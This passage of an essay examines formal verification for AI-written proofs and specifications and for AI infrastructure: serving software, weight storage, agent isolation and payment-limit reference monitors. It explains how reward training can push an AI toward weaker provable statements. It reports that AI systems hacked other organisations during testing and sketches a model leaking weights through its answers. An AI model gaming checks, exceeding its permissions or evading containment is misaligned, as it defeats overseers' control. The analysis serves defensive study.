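Each method also reduces the work the other requires. Fuzz tests supplied the specifications for the OSS-Fuzz proofs, and attempts to formalise Python exposed hundreds of bugs. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model can later serve as a reference for fuzzing, since any difference between the model and the running program points to a mistake in one of them. Testing has no clear stopping point. After a month without a new bug, a tester has to decide whether another month is worth paying for, whereas a finished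 proof settles whether the program has the property being checked.

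## What can still go wrong when proofs are cheap?

A proof checker can't check whether the definitions behind a proof match the real program, or whether the proven statement is the one people wanted. An AI can now write the definitions, the statement and the proof without anyone reading them. Keles points out that people used to assume a verified system's specification wasn't trivial, because researchers' reputations depended on it and their peers reviewed the work. AI produces far too many proofs for peers to review in this way.

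### Models of the wrong program

Engineers often prove facts about a formal description of a large system rather than about the code itself. In an article published by SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, in TLA+, a language for modelling systems whose parts run at the same time. Claude's description passed the syntax check and ran without errors. But it was the one from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol etcd uses, and it had very little to do with etcd's own code.

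The researchers then built SysMoBench, which asks AI models to describe eleven real systems. Most models scored close to 100% on syntax. They averaged about 46% on conformance, which compares the description with recorded runs of the system, and 41% on whether the description had the properties it should.

Claude Sonnet made two typical mistakes with ZooKeeper, a program that helps servers coordinate and elect a leader. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one, but the description kept both:

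```
ZooKeeper:     votes[sender] = new vote
description:   votes = votes ∪ {new vote}
```

A later count could therefore include votes that the real servers had discarded. In the description, servers also ignored messages from election rounds later than their own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then processes the message.

If a description of a program allows something the program can't do, a proof attempt may fail even though the program is correct. This wastes time but draws attention to the mistake in the description. Leaving out something the program can do is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed even if the omitted behavior contains a bug.

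Coding agents that can explore the source code do much better than models answering without tools. Specula, an agent built by the SysMoBench team, gets full marks for conformance and properties on all current tasks. This is good evidence that AI can model real systems, although the conformance score covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one set of recorded runs, the program never used a particular kind of lock, so those runs could not test that part of the description.

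### Statements that mean something else

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal statements. They added errors to correct steps of mathematical reasoning and checked whether the errors survived translation into Lean. One altered step said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A translation system called Kimina produced this:

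```
for every natural number x:   if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3^x is never 5 when x is a natural number. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is impossible, so Lean would accept a proof of this one, whatever number replaced 51. When the step had the right answer, Kimina correctly declared x a real number.

Translation systems sometimes turn a false step into a provable statement, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. They looked for it in 12,784 steps. All four of the specialised translation systems they tested did it often. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to silently correct false ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

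A small change in word order can have a similar effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function f reaches a maximum on a suitable set K:

```
intended:   there is an x in K such that, for every y in K,   f(y) ≤ f(x)
swapped:    for every y in K, there is an x in K such that    f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

The swapped version has a one-step proof, which is to choose x = y, and it says nothing about a maximum.

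*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong, using 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed. AI judges then decided whether it was faithful, meaning that it matched the meaning of the textbook statement.

| System | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 23.8% | 19.8% |
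| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Tolmach and Klaus cite slightly higher figures, 89.5% and 60.5%, for the system in the third row. The judges rejected 67 of that system's compiled translations, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

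Lean's error messages raised the number of faithful translations by GPT-5.2 from 45 to 127, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges' review from 9 to 76. *LeanSide* (2026) describes how a wrong translation can come to compile when the system is translating students' proofs. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the sizes didn't match and Lean rejected the translation. The system then fixed the student's mistake so that the translation would compile, although it was instructed to preserve errors.

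The newest models make far fewer mistakes. A further review, also by AI models, found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the models may have seen these public textbooks in training. Research papers may be harder. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translated 20 optimisation papers into Lean, with complete proofs. A review of one of these translations found that 28 of 32 statements were faithful.

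AI-written specifications for software have similar problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested whether models could turn 581 programming contest problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of them, and the other leading models on 51–58%. The failed specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

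Suppose a program has to find the leftmost 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is position 1. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept position 3.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 13,716 files in which AI had written both a specification and a proof for a Rust program. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks on the specification. In one task, the program had to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification fixed the length of the returned list but didn't require that list to be in the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow [9].

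The 42.3% probably understates how many specifications were good. One check required Verus to prove that the new specification was equivalent to a reference, and Verus can fail to prove something true. Wang and colleagues also found probable defects in 36 of the 61 references they had picked out as suspicious.

### Why an AI might weaken the statement

Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its proof. To show that a program sorts a list, the AI should prove that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If it proves only that the output is in order, it gets the same reward for less work. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time with the full statement and 90% with the weaker one gets three times as much reward from the weaker one, so training will favor the weaker statement even if the AI has no intention to deceive. If the program has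 a bug, the full statement may have no proof at all, and proving the weaker one may be the only way to get the reward.

Cornish and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the systems trained specifically to write Lean showed the problem most. But those systems were also much smaller than the general-purpose models, which could account for some of the difference. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a better test.

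The obvious precaution is to lock the statement while the AI looks for a proof, as *CAPRI* does for repairs. The benchmark *VeriContest* (2026) rejects any answer that alters the given specification or code. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) checked whether models had changed the code or its contract and so proved something easier. Locking keeps the AI from switching to an easier statement during the proof search, but it can't fix a statement that was already wrong.

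### Bugs around the proof

The memory error beneath lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct, was in the code that reserves memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and reserves the total. It does this in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, the sum is

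```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23,   which the computer stores as 23
```

The Lean 4 runtime reserves about 23 bytes, but the program tries to read a vast number of bytes into that space. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error when the size listed for its contents was that large. Every version of Lean 4 released up to then had the flaw.

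A dispute over libcrux, a cryptography library from the company Cryspen, is harder to judge. On 5 February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Bhargavan also drew on experience with HACL*, an earlier verified library. It has about 135,000 lines of C generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the supporting code.

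Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. One concerned a division that should round to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor and then round down:

```
standard:        (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d,   rounded down
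specification:   (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d,      rounded down
```

For x = 0 and d = 1, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The number 1664 is right for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329, so someone probably copied it from there. Another mistake was a lemma that numbers up to 4,095 always fit in a single bit.

The code that users ran had the right formula. A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake, but the project's settings made the proof tool accept that step without checking it. By default, the settings also skipped the check on the false lemma because its module was slow to verify. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

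Bhargavan's claim is defensible in a narrow sense, because the running code was correct in these places and an unchecked proof verifies nothing. But then Cryspen was wrong to call the code verified in its documentation. He said Cryspen had begun revising the documentation that week to be more precise.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and later adopted them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Cryspen's security advisory of 12 February, reproduced by GCVE (2026), credits Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems.

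By June, Kobeissi had counted thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). One of the nine had caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically. The dispute is therefore better evidence about how organisations manage proofs than about whether proofs work. AI may make proofs harder to manage, since very long proofs take more computing time to recheck and developers may be tempted to skip the rechecking.

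### Proofs that don't fit together

Two correct proofs may be impossible to combine. The seL4 team proved its kernel correct under one mathematical definition of C, and CompCert's theorem uses another. To get a theorem about seL4 compiled with CompCert, someone would have to show that the two definitions agree on everything the kernel does. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls this problem "Formal Babel" and says there are dozens of incompatible formal accounts of C, memory and the other things programs depend on.

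Proofs about compiled code can be just as hard to combine. Anthropic's proofs about RISC-V code use Rocq, while DeepMind's proofs about Signal's ARM code use Lean. An app that contained code from both projects would have two sets of proofs but no theorem about the whole app.

Galois wants each major language to have one shared definition and hopes AI will help convert existing work to it. There are smaller precedents, such as the tools for verifying C programs that build on CompCert's definition. But AI also makes it easier to invent a new definition for every project, so easier proofs could lead to even more separate definitions before anyone settles on shared ones.

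### How well do the remedies work?

Mechanical translation reduces the risk that a model differs from the code. A conventional program converts the code into formal definitions by fixed rules, so correcting one rule corrects every translation that used it. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest proving the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for a compiler. CompCert's record is strong evidence that this works, but most translators have no such proof. Cryspen uses Hax to translate Rust for its proofs. Bhargavan lists Hax among the tools that users have to trust, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises gaps in it. Even a perfect translator doesn't ensure that the specification is right.

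Engineers can also run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. SysMoBench shows that this finds many mistakes a syntax check misses, but the comparison covers only the situations someone has tried.

Specifications can be tested too. Agarwal and colleagues made theirs runnable and tried them on cases with known answers. Some cases were "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs, and these exposed mistakes that the official tests missed. An AI judge that only read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that testing caught.

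In Wang and colleagues' study, testing rejected 23.6% of the specifications in files that Verus had accepted. Verus could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to the reference, which left the others undecided. Wang and colleagues also used Verus to try to prove that a specification's conditions were impossible to satisfy. This check needs no reference or test cases, and it would also expose the trick with 3ˣ = 5.

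Deliberately broken programs, like those that MutDafny generates, are good at revealing weak specifications. If the verifier accepts a program that searches the list of 20s from the right, for example, the specification must be missing the word "leftmost". *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses this idea to measure AI-written specifications, counting one as complete only if the verifier rejects every broken version. The method also exposed the gap in the specification of a real system, IronFleet. It is less useful when a specification requires the wrong thing.

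People also have to review the specification, but even experts sometimes disagree about a single statement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of the translations. In another sample, most reviewers accepted a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b, and Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it.

Reviewers would probably catch more mistakes if they saw concrete examples beside the formal text. Someone who overlooks the missing word "leftmost" is likely to notice the mistake when they see that the specification accepts position 3.

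## Which parts of an AI system meet the conditions that made verification work?

Most layers of a chatbot are conventional software and hardware, so engineers can judge them by the same conditions as seL4 or an Intel processor. Software on a server receives each question and runs the model, whose weights sit in the memory of specialised chips. A compiler has translated the model's calculations into instructions for those chips. If the model acts as an agent, other software runs the tools it calls.

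The table rates each layer on the four tests used for the historical projects. Each rating applies only to the property in the first column, because a layer that is easy to verify for one property can be infeasible to verify for another.

| Layer and property | Small core | Crisp specification | Stable interfaces | High cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: calculate correctly | Partly: a few arithmetic units, repeated many times | Partly: a standard defines each addition, but not the order of a long sum | Partly: finished chips don't change, but new designs come often | Yes: a flaw in silicon is hard to repair |
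| Compilers: preserve the program's meaning | No: production compilers are far too long | Partly: reordering a sum changes the rounding | Partly: chips and languages keep changing | Partly: developers can fix the compiler and recompile |
| Serving software: give each user the model's own answer | No: scheduling, memory and chip code can all break it | Yes: one mathematical function, apart from rounding | Partly: text still goes in and out, but model designs change | Yes: one bug can expose many customers |
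| Weight storage: never release the weights | Yes, in a purpose-built device | Yes: no command returns weights | Yes: the device needs few commands | Yes: nobody can recall a stolen model |
| Isolation: let an agent out only through listed channels | Yes, on a kernel like seL4 | Yes: a list of channels | Yes: the kernel need not change with the model | Yes: an agent could attack other companies |
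| Tool permissions: run only the actions a policy allows | Yes: a short checking program | Partly: clear for amounts, unclear for "confidential" | Partly: tools and policies change, but the checker can stay the same | Yes: agents can spend money and delete data |
| Trained weights: behave as people want | No: almost any weight can matter | No: nobody has written one | No: retraining changes the weights | Yes: the model may make important decisions |

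Weight storage and isolation meet the conditions best, and the trained weights meet them least. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* similarly concludes that most machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification". Provers can still verify narrow properties of some networks.

In a June 2026 report on the conventional layers, RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 industry, government and research leaders ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, behind permission systems for agents (third) and a tamper-proof device for weights (eighth). Two of the organisations behind that ranking sell related services, though RAND had outside reviewers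 check for bias.

Experts are less sure that progress will be quick. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about research priorities. The specialists rated access control, protection of the keys to model weights, and secure hardware for running models as very important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. AI has since made proofs cheaper, but it has helped less with the parts of the problem that require new hardware.

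### Chips and compilers

Intel's record makes arithmetic a natural place to start on AI chips. There is much less evidence about verifying their security. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of NVDLA, an open-source AI chip design, but it covers only the block where configuration commands enter. The aim is to catch unauthorised requests before they affect deeper parts of the design. Researchers still lack reliable benchmarks for this work and good ways to describe AI chips abstractly.

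The tools also need checking. Companies rely partly on commercial equivalence checkers to approve chip designs. These tools are meant to prove that a circuit matches a higher-level description. Donaldson and colleagues tested several checkers with designs they knew to be equivalent to something trivial. Some rejected correct designs, and some could also be made to "prove" a false result. The makers have since fixed these bugs.

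Production compilers are too long to verify in full, but engineers can check individual programs that run on the chip. Many of these are GPU kernels, functions that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. A common bug is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. If two threads each add 1 to a total of 5, both may read 5 and write 6, when the total should be 7.

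In *KernelArmor* (2026), an AI agent writes annotations for such code, and an automatic verifier checks that the code has no memory or thread-safety errors. The system produced verified code in every optimisation run, and its average speedup was 99% of what agents achieved when their code didn't have to be verified. The proofs depend on contracts, which are stated assumptions about how other code will call the function, and they don't show that the function calculates the right thing.

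### Keystone and the software that serves models

Keystone, the project to verify model-serving software, is a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL. ARIA funds it through a 2026 call for production-grade security software with machine-checked proofs. The project has only recently begun, so it is evidence of what researchers think is feasible rather than what they have achieved.

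Written as a formula, its specification is roughly:

```
next token = f(weights, this user's text so far)
```

When the model chooses at random between likely tokens, f gives their probabilities. The function f takes no other user's text as an input, so if the software follows the formula exactly, no other user's text can affect the answer, which helps protect privacy.

Real servers use optimisations that make this hard to guarantee. They scatter the data for each conversation across blocks of memory and use a table to find it again. A wrong entry in that table could mix one customer's conversation into another's answer. Servers also add new requests to a running batch and reuse earlier calculations when two prompts begin with the same words. Keystone's task is to prove that software with all these optimisations still refines the simple function.

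Rounding will complicate verification, because other users' requests can change the order in which a server adds numbers. The developers could keep the order constant, which would slow the server somewhat, or write a specification that tolerates small differences. A tolerance would weaken the privacy argument, because the remaining differences could still depend on what other people had sent.

The formula also does not cover timing. If the server answers a prompt faster because it has already processed the same opening words, a user could learn that someone else recently sent those words. Keystone would need a separate specification to rule that out, as the seL4 team did for timing leaks.

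### Keeping the weights in

One way to protect weights is to keep them encrypted until they reach a sealed area of a chip. Irregular, a security company that has published a paper on this with Anthropic, explains that the chip can first send cryptographic evidence of which code is running there. The owner releases the decryption key only if the code is the expected version. This step, called attestation, identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, which a proof could do.

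*AI Security Priorities* describes a more ambitious device that would hold both the weights and the chip that runs the model. Outsiders could send prompts and receive answers, but no command would return the weights. The device is probably several years away. Even if it worked perfectly, a competitor could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model without violating the specification "never release the weights."

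RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar approach to a whole data centre. The design divides the building into separate zones, gives each component only the features it needs, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between zones. It also uses data diodes, which are links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

A data centre that answers questions still has to send the answers out, and an attacker who controlled the model could hide pieces of the weights in them. Limiting the outgoing traffic would slow this down. If the weights take up a terabyte and all answers together are limited to a megabyte per second, stealing the weights this way would take at least 11 days, even if the attacker used every byte of the answers.

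RAND argues that such centres can be built with existing technology, but the next step is still to design them in detail and build prototypes. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use. DEC cancelled its VAX security kernel partly because of similar limits.

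### Isolating an agent

Isolation has the strongest precedent, since attackers with full control of a Linux system could not get past seL4 on Boeing's helicopter. The consequences of failure have also become clearer. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing.

A verified kernel would help in such a case only if the operators had meant to cut the agent off from the internet. If they had given it a connection for its work, the attack could have gone through an approved channel. Most agents also run on large conventional operating systems, so a small core meets the conditions only if the agents are moved to something like seL4. Where a channel has to cross a network, the encryption needs a proof too, which Galois and its partner aim to provide in the WireGuard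 project.

### A payment limit that doesn't depend on the model

An agent needs rules about what it may do within its permitted channels. One way to enforce them is with a reference monitor, a small program that stands between the agent and its tools. The idea dates from 1972. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that intercepts each request and computes the state it would lead to. If the policy allows that state, the monitor runs the tool. Otherwise it blocks the request and returns the reason to the agent.

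Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices, but only to approved suppliers and only up to $10,000 a day. The monitor keeps a running total, which starts each day at zero:

```
allow pay(supplier, amount) only if
    supplier is on the approved list
    amount > 0
    total + amount ≤ 10,000
for each allowed payment:   total = total + amount
```

A day might go like this:

| Agent's request | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
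|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 to an approved supplier | $6,000 | Allow | $6,000 |
| $5,000 to an approved supplier | $11,000 | Block | $6,000 |
| $100 to an unknown account | $6,100 | Block | $6,000 |
| $4,000 to an approved supplier | $10,000 | Allow | $10,000 |

The proof that the total never exceeds $10,000 is short. The total starts at zero, a blocked request leaves it unchanged, and the monitor allows a payment only if the new total is within the limit. As with the water tank, none of these steps depends on how the AI made its choice, so the guarantee still holds after the AI is retrained, and even if a malicious email overrides the agent's instructions.

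The monitor needs the line `amount > 0`. Without it, the agent could request a payment of −$5,000, which would lower the recorded total and let the agent spend more than $10,000 in real money while the theorem about the total stayed true. The monitor must also check and update the total in a single step, to avoid a flaw like the one that emptied the DAO. If the total is $6,000 and two requests for $4,000 arrive together, both could pass the check before either changed the total, and the company would pay out $14,000 in total.

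Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the policy but can't bypass the monitor or change the rules. This assumption holds for the payment agent only if the agent has no bank password, no browser logged in to the bank, and no way to edit the list of suppliers. Engineers would have to establish each of these conditions separately, partly through the isolation layer.

Even then, the agent could pay an approved supplier $9,000 for goods that never arrived, or pay the same invoice on two different days. It could lose $300,000 in a month by wasting $10,000 every day, without breaking the policy. It could also refuse to pay anyone. A rule that every payment must match an invoice and a delivery record would stop some of these mistakes. But the monitor would then depend on those records being right, and it still couldn't check whether the company should have bought the goods.

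A monitor also has advantages over the usual alternatives, which are human approval and review by a second AI. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people who have to approve too many requests will start approving them without looking. A second AI may make the same mistakes as the AI it reviews if the two were trained on similar data.

### When the facts are uncertain

Many policies depend on facts that, unlike a payment amount, a program can only estimate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues discuss a rule against sending confidential company information to outside services. An agent tries to send such a service text based on two messages. A trained classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of being confidential and the second a 25% chance. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as safe would clear both messages and allow the request.

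The chance that at least one is confidential is higher:

```
if the two are independent:   1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59
in the worst case:            0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70
```

In the worst case, the two possibilities never occur together. The method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculates an upper limit on the risk that holds however the facts are related, so it would block the request if the policy allowed at most a 50% risk. To do this quickly, it uses an approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The monitor will therefore block some harmless actions. In tests on agents that use a command line or other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

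The guarantee depends on the probabilities being accurate. An engineer can estimate a detector's error rate by testing it. If it misses nothing in 1,000 trials, its true miss rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't make such errors more likely, and leave it to others to justify this. That is a strong assumption for text, since someone who knows how the detector works can word a message to get past it. The trusted base then includes a trained model again, and the result no longer holds for every set of weights.

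### How much of the risk would remain?

Some researchers expect proofs about infrastructure to remove much of the danger from AI. Omohundro has argued online that provably secure hardware would allow hard limits on how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself. *AI Security Priorities* attributes many of the most serious risks from agents to the tools, data and authority people give them, more than to individual outputs. On this view, engineers can control the most important sources of risk without understanding the model's weights.

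The opposing view is that the most serious risk lies in the model's judgement. A model that gives bad advice, or pursues a goal its users don't share, can do harm through the channels they meant it to use. If Dickson is right that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, nobody can write a policy rule to block them. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed counted both understanding how models work internally and securing the hardware among the important but difficult problems.

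It is easier to compare the two views one harm at a time:

| Harm | What a proof about the infrastructure could do |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights from storage | Prevent it, if the hardware matches its model |
| A competitor trains an imitation on the answers | Nothing, unless the policy also limits the answers |
| An agent escapes a sealed test and attacks a company | Prevent it, if no approved channel leads out |
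| An agent pays a false invoice from an approved supplier | Limit the loss |
| A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | Nothing |

The first view is right about theft and escape, which could be among the most damaging failures. The fourth row also shows that the second view is slightly too strong. A proof can't improve an agent's judgement, but it can limit the damage from bad judgement when a program can count the harm, for example in money or deleted records. Nobody has a comparable way to count the harm from bad advice.

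The risk that remains after verification depends on what people let the system do. A model that only sorts documents in a sealed data centre has few ways to cause harm, and proofs could cover most of them. A company that wants an agent to run its purchasing has to allow purchases, and some of those will be bad. A policy that blocked every bad purchase would have to encode the judgement the company wanted from the agent.
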